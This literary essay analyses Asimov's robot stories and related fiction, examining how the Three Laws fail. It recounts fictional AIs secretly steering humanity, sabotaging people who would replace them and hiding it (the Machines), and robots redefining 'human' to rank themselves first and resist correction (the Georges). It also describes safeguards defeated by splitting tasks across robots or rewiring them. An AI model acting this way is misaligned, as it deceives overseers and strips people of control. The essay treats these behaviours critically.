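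Calvin threatens to leave if anyone touches Lenny. She has studied his brain and is sure that, unlike Nestor 10, he has a complete First Law. She argues that he was only defending himself, as the Third Law requires. Lanning reminds her that the First Law outranks the Third, however minor the harm. Calvin replies that Lenny did not knowingly cause harm, because he had the mind of a baby and did not know how strong he was or how easily a human bone could break.

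Clarke sides with Calvin and finds no breach of the First Law. He also points out that a robot could defend itself against people only if it were quick and dexterous enough to avoid using injurious force, and that poor perception or understanding undermines the Laws in any robot. The wording of the First Law does not mention knowledge, but some such limit seems unavoidable, since a rule built into a brain cannot prevent harm that the brain cannot foresee. (The robots in *The Naked Sun*, which also harm people without knowing it, are a more sinister case.)

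Calvin's defense clears Lenny of blame without making him any safer. People forgive a baby who lashes out partly because babies are weak. Bogert says that he and Lanning don't blame Lenny either, but "the public will." Under Calvin's defense, the company can promise customers only that a robot will not hurt them if it understands what it is doing.

### "Advertise the fact"

Calvin then tells the two men that the accident is just what the company needs. U.S. Robots cannot attract good researchers. The tours have not helped, and higher wages have brought in people who care mainly about money. She thinks robotics has become dull, because a computer designs each brain for a single job and nothing is left to discover. She has learned from working with Lenny how to form new pathways in a brain after it is built. The company could make robots with only the basic pathways and train them for one job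 after another.

Bogert objects that nobody could trust the First Law in robots that start out so ignorant. "Exactly," Calvin answers. "Advertise the fact." She proposes a research institute, on the Moon if people on Earth won't accept it, and wants the company to stress to applicants that the work is dangerous. She says that nuclear technology and space travel are dangerous too, and that "the spice of danger will add to the lure." She asks whether the promise of absolute security has ever done anything to calm the public.

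The tour and Ninheimer's lawsuit both support her on that last point. As long as U.S. Robots claims that its robots cannot fail, a single believable accusation threatens the whole business, even when the robot is innocent. If the company admitted some danger, it could survive a real injury. But Calvin's plan for recruits is sounder than her answer to the public. Researchers who go to the Moon have chosen the risk, but a family or university that takes in a robot needs to know whether it has learned enough to be safe, and Calvin does not explain how anyone would tell.

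Bogert thinks she may "just possibly" be right. Since a robot has hurt a man and people know about it, he is willing to put her idea to the directors, but the story ends before they meet. He also suspects she thought of it to keep Lenny, who is calling from the next room for his "Mommie".

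## The Naked Sun: robots used as murder weapons

Susan Calvin excused Lenny because he did not know he could break a man's arm by brushing it aside. In Asimov's 1957 novel *The Naked Sun*, a murderer exploits the same kind of ignorance in robots. If the First Law prevents only the harm that a robot can foresee, anyone who controls what the robot knows can use it to kill.

Elijah Baley, the detective who works this out, is a New York policeman living thousands of years after Calvin. He first appears in *The Caves of Steel* (1954), where he must work a murder case with R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot built to pass for human. At first, Baley dislikes robots as much as his neighbors do. EBSCO's *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun by Isaac Asimov* says both novels force him to confront his fears and prejudices.

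### Earth and Solaria

The Earth of *The Caves of Steel* has eight billion people, crowded into enclosed Cities. The Spacers, whose ancestors left to settle other planets, are richer and stronger, and they want Earth to accept robots. But robots take jobs, and an Earthman who loses his job also loses the rank that entitles him to small comforts. In Baley's police department, a robot called R. Sammy has replaced an errand boy.

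Early in the novel, customers at a shoe store refuse to let robot clerks serve them, and an angry crowd gathers. Daneel draws a blaster and threatens to shoot. The crowd believes he is a man and backs down. He tells Baley afterward that he could not have fired under any circumstances, so the threat would not have worked if the crowd had known he was a robot.

These people resent robots but don't much fear that one will attack them. Like Professor Ninheimer, they object to what robots do when they work properly. Their confidence in the First Law doesn't reconcile them to robots, and it even makes robots safer to attack.

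The public does not know that a robot has already helped a murderer. Julius Enderby, the police commissioner, has killed a Spacer scientist whom he mistook for Daneel, the robot he meant to destroy. The Spacers search their visitors, so Enderby had the robot R. Sammy carry a blaster to him across the open country, where no City dweller could bear to walk, and take it back the same way. R. Sammy did not know what the blaster was for. The Spacers eventually agree to drop the case, and Baley offers Enderby his silence if he will help persuade Earth's opponents of robots to support the settlement of new planets, so the killing and R. Sammy's part in it stay secret.

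Solaria, the Spacer world in *The Naked Sun*, has 20,000 people and 200 million robots, or 10,000 robots per person. Aurora, the Spacer world with the next highest ratio, has fifty per person. Solarians live on enormous estates and talk to each other through three-dimensional images. Most of them are disgusted by being in the same room as another person, but they are never out of reach of a robot. A Solarian sociologist, Anselmo Quemot, compares the robots to the helots, the serfs of ancient Sparta. Unlike the Spartans, the Solarians feel no need to guard against a revolt.

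Solaria has no police, so when somebody beats the scientist Rikaine Delmarre to death, its government has to ask Earth for Baley. The Solarians suspect Delmarre's wife, Gladia, because nobody else would have come close enough to hit him. She was found unconscious near the body, along with a robot whose brain had been ruined by the shock of seeing a man killed. Nobody found a weapon. By the time Baley arrives, robots have cleaned the room and the Solarians have scrapped the damaged robot, unaware that it was the murder weapon. It did not occur to them that the robot might be evidence, whereas on Earth a robot found beside a corpse would have caused a riot.

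### "To its knowledge"

Baley witnesses the second attack while talking by image to Hannis Gruer, the head of Solarian security. Gruer, who is eating, takes a drink and collapses, poisoned. No other person is in the house, and Baley can only shout for Gruer's robots to help him. Gruer survives, but he is too ill to work.

If only robots handled the drink, a robot must have poisoned it or served it, which the First Law seems to rule out. Baley answers that people routinely quote the Law without an essential qualification. He restates it: "A robot may do nothing that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being." The inaction clause needs the same qualification, since a robot cannot rescue somebody from a danger it knows nothing about. Baley suspects that people leave the qualification out deliberately.

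He puts the point to Jothan Leebig, Solaria's leading roboticist, with an example about a glass of milk. A murderer who simply tells a robot to poison a man will get nowhere. He can divide the job in two:

1. He gives the first robot a liquid and tells it to add some to a glass of milk. He says that the liquid is harmless, that he only wants to see its effect on milk, and that he will then throw the mixture away. He orders the robot to forget the errand afterward.
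2. He tells a second robot, which knows nothing about the first, to take the glass of milk to the man he wants to kill.

To foresee the death, a robot would have to know both that the milk is poisoned and that someone will drink it. The first robot knows that something has been added to the milk but believes nobody will drink it, while the second knows somebody will drink it but believes it is ordinary milk. Each robot checks its own action against the Law and finds nothing wrong. The Law provides no way to check the two actions together, and only the murderer knows about both.

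A murderer might be able to use a single robot by telling it that the poison is a flavoring. But a robot that knows someone is about to drink an unfamiliar liquid has good reason to be careful. Dividing the task between two robots removes that reason, because the first doesn't know that anyone will drink the liquid and the second doesn't know that an unfamiliar liquid has been added.

The method could fail if the robots compared notes or somebody questioned them before the evidence disappeared. In "Galley Slave", Ninheimer did not dare order Easy to forget, because the company's experts would have detected it. The only such expert on Solaria is Leebig, the murderer. Solarian robots also take orders by radio, so he can direct the murder from his own estate.

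The same method nearly kills Baley. While he is visiting the farm where robots raise Solaria's children, a boy shoots a poisoned arrow at him and just misses. A robot gave the boy the arrow. As Baley reconstructs it, one robot could have treated the arrow without knowing that it was using poison, and another could have handed it over without knowing it had been treated. This time the final step is left to a child, who is not bound by the First Law.

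Delmarre's murder also required a person to strike the blow. Leebig had been developing robots with detachable limbs, and one of them was in the room. He knew that the Delmarres quarreled and that Gladia had violent rages, so he arranged for the robot to give her one of its arms during a quarrel. She struck her husband with it, then fainted and could not remember doing so. The robot understood what it had done only when Delmarre was dying, and because the First Law was still in force, the knowledge destroyed its brain.

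This is the least convincing of the three attacks. Leebig has to rely on a robot not guessing what a furious woman will do when it hands her a heavy metal arm, though it has good reason to suspect her. The poisoning doesn't depend on a slow-witted robot. The robot carrying the milk sees nothing suspicious, and even a much cleverer one would have served it if it believed what it had heard.

### Warships that believe every ship is empty

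Beyond the murder of a colleague, Leebig was working on uncrewed spaceships controlled by positronic brains. Fandom's *The Naked Sun* notes that the Three Laws make robots fighting a war unthinkable in Asimov's universe. Baley realizes that such a ship could fight a war without breaking the Laws.

The robotic brain of a ship that has never had a crew would naturally assume that other ships have none either. Its makers could strengthen the assumption by making it unable to receive messages from an enemy, who might tell it that there were people aboard. If ordered to attack, it would believe that it was destroying a machine, so it could kill thousands of people without the First Law stopping it.

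Leebig's robot ship would also be a better warship. It would need no living quarters, food, water or air, so it could carry more weapons and armor, and with a brain in direct control it could outmaneuver any ship with a crew. Baley thinks a single one could defeat whole fleets. The Spacers live for centuries and are reluctant to risk their lives in battle, and Solaria has hardly any people to send. Leebig's ships would remove both obstacles. Gruer had been trying to describe this conspiracy when he drank the poison. Delmarre, a conscientious Solarian, had refused to go along with Leebig and had warned Gruer of the danger.

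Hyper Base had to change the First Law to get the robots it wanted, and Bogert could find the change when he analyzed the brain. Leebig leaves the Law intact. By Baley's time the Laws are so deep in the design of positronic brains that, according to a roboticist in *The Caves of Steel*, nobody could omit them without working out the basic theory again. An inspector who examined one of Leebig's ships would therefore find a complete First Law. To see the danger, he would have to ask what the ship believed about other ships and whether anyone could correct that belief.

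The warships also show how little a robot's good intentions toward people protect them. R. Sammy carried one weapon for one man, but a ship's brain could carry out an entire war, and the more faithfully it obeyed, the more people would die. The deception would be harder against an inhabited planet, where a ship that looked closely would see cities and people, than in open space, where it might see only the hulls of other ships.

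### What the Solarians hear, and what they do not

Leebig at first rejects the idea that robots could take part in a murder. Baley has to lead him through the milk example one order at a time, and although Leebig hates the conclusion, he cannot show that either robot would refuse. He has good reason to want the subject dropped, since an investigator who accepts the method will look for someone who knows robots well. Baley gets him to cooperate by threatening to visit in person, which terrifies him.

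Corwin Attlebish, the Solarian official who takes over from Gruer, tries to send Baley home, and Baley has to bully him into letting the investigation continue. Before Baley came, officials had considered only which person could have stood near Delmarre, and the Solarians counted the robots as part of the house.

On Earth, news that robots could be used as murder weapons would have given people who already hated robots another argument against them. People there could have banned robots and gone on living much as before. Solarians who stopped trusting robots would have to rely on other people, whose company they can hardly bear, for food, medical care and raising children. Roger MacBride Allen's later novels take up this dependence on robots. Solarians have little to gain by believing Baley unless they can also change how they live. Suspicion would be particularly hard to live with, because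 any robot could unknowingly bring poison if somebody told it the wrong thing, and people could not protect themselves by avoiding particular robots.

Baley gathers the suspects by image and accuses Leebig. He explains how robots could have carried out the attacks and what the crewless ships were for. Daneel, whom the Solarians believe to be human, is on his way to Leebig's estate to secure his records. When Leebig learns that somebody is coming in person, he panics and swallows poison, unaware, as Fandom points out, that the visitor he fears is a robot.

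Daneel had no wish to hurt Leebig and did not foresee that his arrival would make Leebig kill himself. Once again, a person died after a robot went where it was sent. Under Baley's restatement of the First Law, Daneel was not at fault, and neither were the robots Leebig used, although Baley had seen how Leebig reacted to the thought of a visitor.

The Solarians accept Leebig as the murderer. Baley does not tell them that Gladia struck the blow, and he arranges for her to go to Aurora, where she can live among people. Fandom attributes his silence partly to the attraction between them. He also has a moral reason, because Leebig had used Gladia's temper much as he had used the robots' ignorance. The official story has an obvious flaw, since a man who would rather die than let somebody into his house could hardly have stood over Delmarre and beaten him to death. The Solarians are relieved to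 have a culprit and do not question it.

Baley tells a small group the dangerous fact about robots and conceals a fact about a woman. Neither decision causes a panic. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), set about two years later, a popular drama has made his Solarian case famous among the Spacers. The people of Aurora recognize him from it, but they still keep fifty robots each.

### A companion with a knife in her pocket

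Drew Hancock's film *Companion* (2025) also features a robot used as a murder weapon, this time during a weekend at a lake house. Iris believes she is Josh's girlfriend, but she is a robot he controls. When their rich host, Sergey, tries to rape her, she kills him with a knife. Film Threat's *Companion* recounts that she discovers the knife in her pocket. Josh has tampered with her programming to make the killing possible. According to Sportskeeda's *Companion 2025 ending explained*, he and his friend Kat want Sergey's fortune and intend to report Iris as a broken unit.

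Iris knows that she is stabbing a man, so her ignorance is different from that of the robots with the milk. She does not know that she is a robot or that the weekend is a trap. Her altered programming makes her more like the reprogrammed killers of the *Doctor Who* serial "The Robots of Death". Josh needs the alteration because her safeguards might have held if he had only deceived her. He also needs her ignorance, since she might have attacked anyone if she had simply been made violent.

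The Wellesley News' *A spoiler filled Companion review* describes Iris as essentially a weapon that the conspirators meant to "kill" afterward. Leebig benefited when the Solarians scrapped a damaged robot without asking what it had been used for. Josh counts on people doing the same, because people in his world readily believe that a robot is defective. Apple TV's *Companion* advertises the film with his version of events, telling viewers that an android has "gone haywire."

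## "The Evitable Conflict" and "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him": robots reinterpret the Laws in secret

Leebig committed his crimes by keeping facts from robots, but in two of Asimov's other stories, robots hide from people how they now interpret the Three Laws. The public stays calm in both stories because almost nobody knows the robots' interpretation has changed.

An earlier story, "Evidence" (1946), introduces Stephen Byerley, a district attorney running for mayor. His opponent, Francis Quinn, says Byerley is a robot because nobody has seen him eat or sleep. Susan Calvin explains that breaking one of the Laws would prove Byerley human, but that keeping them would prove nothing, since he might be "a very good man." Byerley refuses an X-ray on grounds of privacy. Antirobot feeling rises until U.S. Robots has to put armed guards around its plants. Byerley's own staff quietly spread the word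 that he is unable to hit anyone. At a rally, a heckler dares him to, and he knocks the man down while the world watches. Calvin tells a reporter that Byerley is human, and he wins. Later she tells him that a robot could have hit the heckler without breaking the First Law if the heckler was also a robot. Byerley has his body atomized when he dies, so nobody can ever find out whether he was a robot.

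The voters, who fear that robots will turn violent, are reassured when they see their candidate punch somebody. Calvin corrects her statement publicly only in the interview that frames *I, Robot*. She also tells Byerley that a robot would make an ideal ruler, and that it would step down after a decent term because people would be hurt to learn that a robot had governed them. On this view, the First Law can oblige a robot to deceive the public.

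### Small errors in a perfect economy

"The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place in 2052, when Byerley is finishing his second term as World Co-ordinator. Four Regions have replaced the nations. Each has a Machine, an enormous positronic computer that plans production for the Region's farms, mines and factories. The Machines cannot enforce their instructions, but people follow them, and unemployment, shortages and war have disappeared.

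World Steel has recently produced 20,000 long tons too much, the Mexican Canal is two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have fallen behind, and a food plant at Tientsin in China is laying people off. Each problem is minor on its own, but Byerley worries that the Machines are failing, and that without them the wars will come back.

Vincent Silver, the research director of U.S. Robots, says the Machines correct themselves and cannot be wrong. He also says that nobody can check them, because no human being understands their brains. Mathematicians spent years calculating one brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and continued this way for ten steps. Byerley had Silver's staff ask a Machine, in strict secrecy, why its steel figures had turned out wrong. It replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver thinks either the Machine lacked data, which he doubts,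 or the First Law prevented it from discussing data that implied harm to a human being.

Byerley then visits the four officials who run the Regions. In Shanghai, Ching Hso-lin is responsible for the welfare of 1.7 billion people, but he calls his job a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. The East lives largely on yeast, he explains, with more than two thousand strains that need different diets, and vats close and open as tastes change. Waste has risen from about a thousandth of one percent of production to somewhat less than a tenth of one percent, which he attributes to the industry's growth. He is puzzled, however, by the case of Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant and went out of business when a more efficient one opened in the same city. The Machine would normally have warned Vrasayana to modernize or merge, but it did not.

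Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, laughs off the delay to the canal. He regards the Machine as a labor-saving device that his people could manage without. After some thought, he remembers a cave-in that he believes killed nobody. The engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca, had failed to allow for heavy rain. Villafranca swore that he had followed the Machine faithfully and that it had given a different answer the first time. Ngoma's people didn't believe him and offered him a lower position, so he quit.

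In Geneva, Madame Szegeczowska describes Europe as old, sleepy and content to depend on the North. The Almaden mines belong to a Northern company, Consolidated Cinnabar, and she suspects that its directors have not been consulting the Machine. They are now selling the mines to a group of Spaniards, whom she trusts to follow instructions.

Hiram Mackenzie, in Ottawa, is the only one of the four trained in robotics. He rules out false data because a Machine compares each new figure with all the data it already has. If somebody reported an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa, it would not give an answer. A liar would have to invent a whole set of mutually consistent figures, and the Machine would probably still detect the lie. Mackenzie adds that the Machine's data is incomplete. Cotton buyers grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it, and since they cannot say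 exactly what they are judging, nobody can give the Machine the data to replace them.

Byerley reasons that if the Machines work and their data are sound, people must be ignoring the answers. He suspects the Society for Humanity, a small group of powerful people who resent taking orders from a computer. Vrasayana and Villafranca belong to it, as do five directors of World Steel and at least one man at Consolidated Cinnabar. He thinks they are sabotaging the economy to destroy public faith in the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society, dismiss its members from responsible posts, and make applicants for executive and technical jobs swear that they don't belong to it. He admits that this would mean giving up some basic civil liberties.

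### Calvin's answer

Calvin tells Byerley that his plan will fail, and points out that the members of the Society have all done badly, losing a factory, a mine and a career between them. Byerley replies that people who ignore good advice naturally suffer for it, but Calvin does not think anyone can effectively disobey a Machine, because it uses each departure from its instructions as data for the next problem. If a director always makes a tenth more steel than the Machine tells him to, and 110,000 tons are needed, it will tell him to make 100,000. The Machine must therefore have intended the overproduction at World Steel.

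She explains that the Machines work for everybody at once, so their First Law has become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm." Economic disruption does humanity the most harm, and nothing would disrupt the economy more than the loss of the Machines, so they must protect themselves by removing the people who want to get rid of them. They still have to avoid harming individuals more than necessary, so Vrasayana has a new job with less responsibility and is not in want.

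The Machines redefine "a human being" in the First Law as "humanity", which also changes the priority of the Laws. Once they regard their own survival as necessary to humanity, self-preservation moves from the Third Law to the First and outranks obedience.

The same Law explains the Machine's silence. Calvin notices that it refused to give an explanation but did not deny that one existed. If people knew that the Machines were steering them, they would be unhappy and their pride would suffer, and a Machine must not make people unhappy. Calvin suggests that people might be better off with farming and no cities, a rigid caste system, or no government at all. She thinks the Machines would know which was best, and would take humanity there without saying so because people would resist the change.

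Byerley concludes that the Society for Humanity is right and that people no longer have a say in their own future. Calvin answers that they never had one, because they were always at the mercy of economic forces, the weather and war. Byerley calls this horrible, but Calvin replies that it is perhaps wonderful, because every conflict can now be avoided and only the Machines are inevitable.

Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, takes the ending as an early sign of Asimov's belief in central government, including systems that make people cooperate against their inclinations. He quotes a 1987 editorial in which Asimov said he would rather be governed by a distant bureaucrat than by the neighborhood bully. But citizens can find out what a bureaucrat has done and demand a different one. The Machines hide what they do and ruin the careers of people who want to replace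 them.

Calvin offers her account as a guess based on a lifetime with robots, and it has some gaps. It requires the Machines to predict people almost perfectly, though Mackenzie has just described a kind of judgment that they cannot analyze. Ngoma recalls a labor shortage in Mexico that arose because there were too few women nearby and nobody had thought to give the Machine data about sex. That looks like an ordinary mistake. No one connects the Society with the layoffs at Tientsin, where a few thousand people lost their jobs. Calvin's theory allows any failure to be called deliberate, and the Machines will neither confirm nor deny it. She makes one testable prediction, that Byerley will meet trouble at every turn if he moves against the Society, but the story ends before he tries.

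If she is right, the harm is also less gentle than she suggests. Villafranca was telling the truth. The Machine gave him a wrong answer, let a section of the canal collapse, and then produced the right answer so that he would take the blame. Nobody died, as far as Ngoma remembers, but the collapse was dangerous. People dismissed Villafranca's account just because he belonged to the Society.

The public has little chance of noticing anything, since even the four officials best placed to investigate see no cause for concern. Ngoma and Mackenzie both think of the Machine as a convenience or a tool. Calvin's attitude is harder to understand, because in "Liar!" she drove Herbie insane for lying to spare her feelings, and now she admires the Machines for deceiving the whole world on the same principle. But five years later she tells the reporter everything, and the book ends before anyone reacts.

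### The Zeroth Law

Asimov returned to Calvin's revised Law thirty-five years later in *Robots and Empire* (1985), set almost two centuries after Baley's death. In the novel, Daneel concludes that a robot must not injure humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. He calls this the Zeroth Law because it outranks the First. Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation of *The Caves of Steel* had already come close to the same idea. In his version, Baley reflects that a robot might harm a person if it could prove that humanity would benefit.

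Daneel's partner is R. Giskard Reventlov, a robot who can read and alter minds. Only Daneel knows about this ability. Looper's *Foundation Season 3* quotes a scene in which Daneel rescues Giskard ahead of Gladia, the woman from Solaria, and explains that Giskard can do more for humanity than she can. The original First Law would not have allowed this, because it did not provide for comparing a person with a robot, however useful the robot was.

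The two robots discover that a pair of Spacers, Kelden Amadiro and Levular Mandamus, plan to make the Earth's crust radioactive. Amadiro wants to finish within years, while Mandamus would spread the process over many decades. Giskard stops Amadiro by altering his mind. He then lets Mandamus go ahead, because he believes people will do better if they have to leave Earth and settle the galaxy, and erases Mandamus's memory of it. But he cannot be certain that humanity will benefit, and the resulting conflict with the First Law destroys his brain after he has passed his powers to Daneel.

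The Machines took away a few people's positions, whereas Giskard allows somebody to make Earth uninhabitable and leaves Daneel as the only one who remembers the choice. In the novel his forecast is correct, since the settlers go on to found a galactic empire, but his reasoning is weak. To justify his decision, he would have to show that people would otherwise have left Earth too late or not at all, and his own brain fails because he cannot be sure. The critic David Langford, reviewing the book in the magazine *White Dwarf* in 1987, summed up the new Law as the end justifying the means, and thought it strange that Asimov did not seem worried.

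In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), Daneel tells a human visitor that the Zeroth Law solved the robots' problems in theory, but that in practice they could never decide what it required, even though he has secretly guided history for some 20,000 years. An injury to a person can be "estimated and judged," he says, but "humanity is an abstraction." Calvin's Machines seemed to avoid this difficulty by measuring harm in tons of steel and days of work, but they had no such figures for whether people would be happier on farms. In the 2025 season of the television series *Foundation*, Demerzel, its version of Daneel, explains that the Zeroth Law allowed robots to fight a war against humans. She also confesses to arranging a bombing that killed millions, according to Soap Central's *Foundation Season 3 Episode 4 recap*.

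*Robots and Empire* also shows a much cruder way around the First Law. According to Fandom's *Robots and Empire* page, a robot overseer on Solaria attacks D.G. Baley, a spaceship captain descended from the detective. Daneel works out that she counts only people with a Solarian accent as human. The captain thinks this endangers Solarians too, since the smallest slip in speech might get one of them attacked. Under this definition, the overseer can obey the First Law and still kill nearly everyone in the galaxy. Her makers evidently chose the definition for her, whereas two robots in "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) reach a new one on their own.

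### A robot that nobody fears

More than a century after Calvin's death, U.S. Robots is close to ruin. The Machines solved an ecological crisis, then decided that people were becoming dependent on them, that this dependence was a kind of harm, and that the First Law required them to shut themselves down. Keith Harriman, the company's research director, thinks their shutdown only strengthened the Frankenstein complex. Earth still bans robots, and the Moon no longer needs them. Gunnar Eisenmuth, the world government's second most powerful official, gives the company about two years to close before the government takes it over.

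Harriman blames the Second Law. In space, robots took orders from experts, but on Earth they would meet children, criminals and well-meaning fools, and the Law requires them to obey any human being. So he has built the JG series, called Georges, which learn to weigh a person's intelligence, maturity, social position and sense of responsibility before obeying. They apply the same judgment to the First Law when every possible action will hurt somebody, whereas older robots saved the larger number of people. The opponents of robots had demanded better judgment, but now they object that a robot has no right to brand one person inferior to another. Harriman can't answer them, so he asks the newest model, George Ten, to find a solution.

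Harriman tells George Ten to keep the project secret because people would reject any plan that came from a robot. George Ten asks whether the secrecy is wrong, and when he hears the reason, he calls it the correct procedure. He then asks to see the outside world. Harriman has him flown illegally to the garden of Maxwell Robertson, the company's main shareholder. The pilot is so uneasy that he stays in the aircraft ready to take off, but he tells nobody because he fears losing his job.

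George Ten also asks for the help of George Nine, the model before him, because he finds it hard to give up an idea once he has thought of it and another robot might see its flaws. They reason that people fear robots as competitors. A robot shaped like an animal would seem less of a rival, but an animal-shaped robot that could talk and think would offend people even more. It would need a simpler brain, which would have no room for the Three Laws. So George Ten asks when a robot could do without them. It would not need the Third Law if it were cheap to replace, the Second if it had a few fixed responses and needed no orders, or the First if none of those responses could endanger anyone. George Nine finds no mistake in this, but the thought of a robot without the Laws leaves him hardly able to move.

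Harriman shows Eisenmuth the result, a mechanical bird five inches long. It catches fifty fruit flies released from a jar, taking only that species, and returns to his hand. Harriman promises that other models could control other pests, pollinate plants and mix the soil. Eisenmuth asks sensible questions about the effect on nature and whether anyone can call the birds back, but neither man mentions the Three Laws. Eisenmuth soon imagines his name attached to a great reform. The company agrees to build no more robots in human form in return for permission to make robot animals.

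For two centuries people had refused to live with robots that carried the Three Laws, the strongest safeguard anyone could design. They accept the robot animals, which don't have the Laws, because a small bird that eats insects doesn't look like a rival. This is reasonable for the bird itself, since a machine that can only catch fruit flies is safer than one that can do anything and is restrained only by the Laws. But Harriman also intends the animals to change how people see robots, and he tells Robertson that once people are used to a robot bird and a robot worm, they will come to accept a robot man. Until then he plans to keep the most advanced Georges in the factory and, if anyone finds them, to say that they help with research on the animals.

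### How the Georges become human

Harriman is deceiving the government, and the Georges are deceiving him. They sit in storage with barely enough power to think, whispering a word or a syllable at a time, and in a conversation that takes a month they agree on what the Laws require. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. The Second Law tells a robot to obey human beings. Since a George must choose between people who give conflicting orders, he has to define "human being".
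2. He cannot go by appearance, because two people who look alike may differ in intelligence, education and responsibility.
3. He should therefore obey the person most fit "by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order. If he cannot avoid harming someone, he should make sure that the fittest person suffers least.
4. George Ten asks which of the reasoning individuals George Nine has met is the fittest, disregarding shape. Nine answers, "You."
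5. Ten objects that he is a robot, and that their brains can tell metal from flesh. Nine replies that his need to disregard shape is stronger than that distinction, so Ten is a human being. Ten says the same of Nine.
6. The Laws therefore put the two of them, and later robots like them, ahead of everybody else.

The argument goes wrong at the fourth step. Until then, the Georges are ranking human beings. Ten then asks about "reasoning individuals", a larger group that includes robots, and they treat the best of that group as the best human being, although outranking humans does not make a robot human.

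Ten raises the right objection. Nine's answer gives no reason to believe that Ten is human; it only reports which of two tendencies in his own brain is stronger. But the strength of such tendencies determines what a positronic brain does, which is why no argument about the proper order of the Laws would have moved Speedy from his circle on Mercury. Harriman wanted robots that looked past people's outward differences, and he made that habit so strong that it also overrides the difference between people and robots. Nine's answer therefore correctly predicts how the Georges will behave.

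George Nine is not much of a check on George Ten either. He comes from the same designers and has the same habit of disregarding shape, so he is likely to miss the same mistake. Each robot names the other as the fittest individual he knows. They have met only a few people from the company, and everything else they know about humanity comes from films.

Harriman had assured George Ten that even the most valuable robot must destroy himself to save the most useless human being, and that nobody could tamper with this rule. But if the Georges count as human, the First Law protects them without any change to the rule, and other people may have to give way. Like Calvin's Machines, the Georges end up with their own survival near the top of the Laws, but the Machines at least believed they were surviving for everyone else's sake, as does the central computer in the film *I, Robot*.

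Harriman could probably have stopped the Georges by defining a human being as a creature of flesh and blood, but a robot might still fit that definition. In "Evidence", Lanning says that U.S. Robots has already experimented with growing human skin and flesh over a robot's frame. A maker can also use a strict definition to exclude people on purpose, as the Solarian overseer shows.

Reger finds the ending unusually sinister for Asimov, and thinks the Georges share Asimov's own view of how irrational people are. The story also largely supports the opponents of robots. Harriman dismisses most of their distrust as superstition, but they had warned that a robot able to rank people would treat some of them as inferior. The Georges start with that ability and end up treating all of humanity as inferior. The public is wrong to relax when the robots change shape.

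George Ten suggested the robot animals so that people would come to depend on robots throughout the natural world and then accept robots like himself. By then it may be too late to object. He thinks that people might still notice their error and try to correct it, and that they must not. The Georges have steered Harriman with this in mind at every consultation. Harriman gives George Ten no more credit for the plan than he would give a slide rule.

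In *The Complete Robot*, Asimov calls "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story", the kind he had started writing robot stories to get away from, and says he kept strictly to the Three Laws when he wrote it. He placed it beside "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), his favorite of all his robot stories, in which another robot, Andrew Martin, openly asks people to count him as human. Andrew replaces his body part by part, gives up his immortality, and pleads his case until the World Legislature agrees on his two-hundredth birthday.

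## The Robots of Death and Pluto: killings that institutions conceal

In "The Robots of Death", a four-part *Doctor Who* serial that the BBC broadcast in early 1977, a mining company keeps secrets that by the end include a massacre. Chris Boucher modeled the serial on Asimov's detective novels. The A.V. Club's *Doctor Who (Classic)* compares its two undercover investigators, a man called Poul and a robot called D84, to Baley and Daneel. Tessier's *The Robots of Death* adds that David Collings, who plays Poul, had already played Daneel in a television version of *The Naked Sun*.

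### Nine people and a strangler

Storm Mine 4 is an enormous vehicle that crawls across a desert planet, sucking up the ore that sandstorms bring to the surface. Its human crew of nine are almost two years into their tour and hope to go home rich. Robots do nearly all the work. The Doctor, who travels through time and space, arrives with his companion Leela, a tribal warrior, just as somebody strangles the meteorologist, Chub.

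According to Doctor Who Guide, shortly before Chub dies, he tells a crewmate who is getting a massage from a robot a story about a robot masseur that tore off a client's arm. Somebody else has heard the story but thinks it was a leg. Dask, the chief engineer and the best person the crew can ask, assures them that a robot has a million "constrainers" and that all of them would have to fail before it could malfunction. But Dask is really Taren Capel, a brilliant roboticist in disguise, and he is about to use robots to kill them all.

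After the murder, the crew suspect everybody except the robots, which carry away the dead and lock up the suspects. The two strangers look guiltiest. Chub's body has a red disc on it, of the kind that technicians put on deactivated robots and jokingly call a corpse marker, but instead of suspecting a robot, Poul wonders whether Dask, who identified the disc, is attempting a double bluff. The crew also have old grudges. Zilda comes from one of the planet's founding families, which has lost its money, and she hates the commander, Uvanov, who has worked his way up and resents her class.

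Capel had sent the mining company letters threatening a robot revolution, and the company took them seriously enough to put Poul and D84 aboard in secret, but it did not warn the crew. Nobody had a picture of Capel, so the investigators could not identify him, but a warning might at least have made the crew consider the robots as suspects. It might not have been enough, since even Poul, who was aboard because of the letters, tells the Doctor that a robot cannot have killed Chub.

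### How Capel gets round the safeguard

The robots have a prime directive not to kill. Capel pushes a probe into a robot's brain and alters the circuits so the directive no longer holds. He then gives the robot a corpse marker and the name of a victim, and the robot repeats the order in the same polite voice it uses for routine orders.

This alteration is far more drastic than the one at Hyper Base. The Nestors lost the duty to rescue people but kept the ban on harming them, whereas Capel's robots lose the ban and receive orders to kill. Capel's robots also know what they are doing, unlike the Solarian robots that carried poison without knowing it.

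Robots raised Capel, and he calls them his brothers and says he is freeing them. io9's *Is This The Greatest Killer Robot Story Of All Time?* points out that he never asks what they want. He programs them to kill, and they have no more choice about it than about any other order. They feel no loyalty to him and know him only by his voice, so the Doctor has Leela release helium into the workshop. Capel's voice rises until the chief robot, SV7, no longer recognizes it and kills him, taking him for one of the humans he had ordered it to kill. Capel had removed the one rule that protected everybody and was relying on the robots' recognizing his voice to protect himself. D84, a robot whose brain still contains that rule, destroys himself to stop the altered robots.

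### "The end of this civilisation"

Partway through the investigation, Leela asks the Doctor what happens if the strangler is a robot. He answers, "Oh, I should think it's the end of this civilisation."

The people of Kaldor, as the sequels name the planet, are uneasy about robots, yet they depend on them more and more, which makes them more uneasy. io9 notes that robots in the capital work as masseurs, nannies and sometimes police. People who stopped trusting them could not simply send them away. In the A.V. Club's view, Capel threatens this society less by trying to conquer it than by proving that its foundations were always weak.

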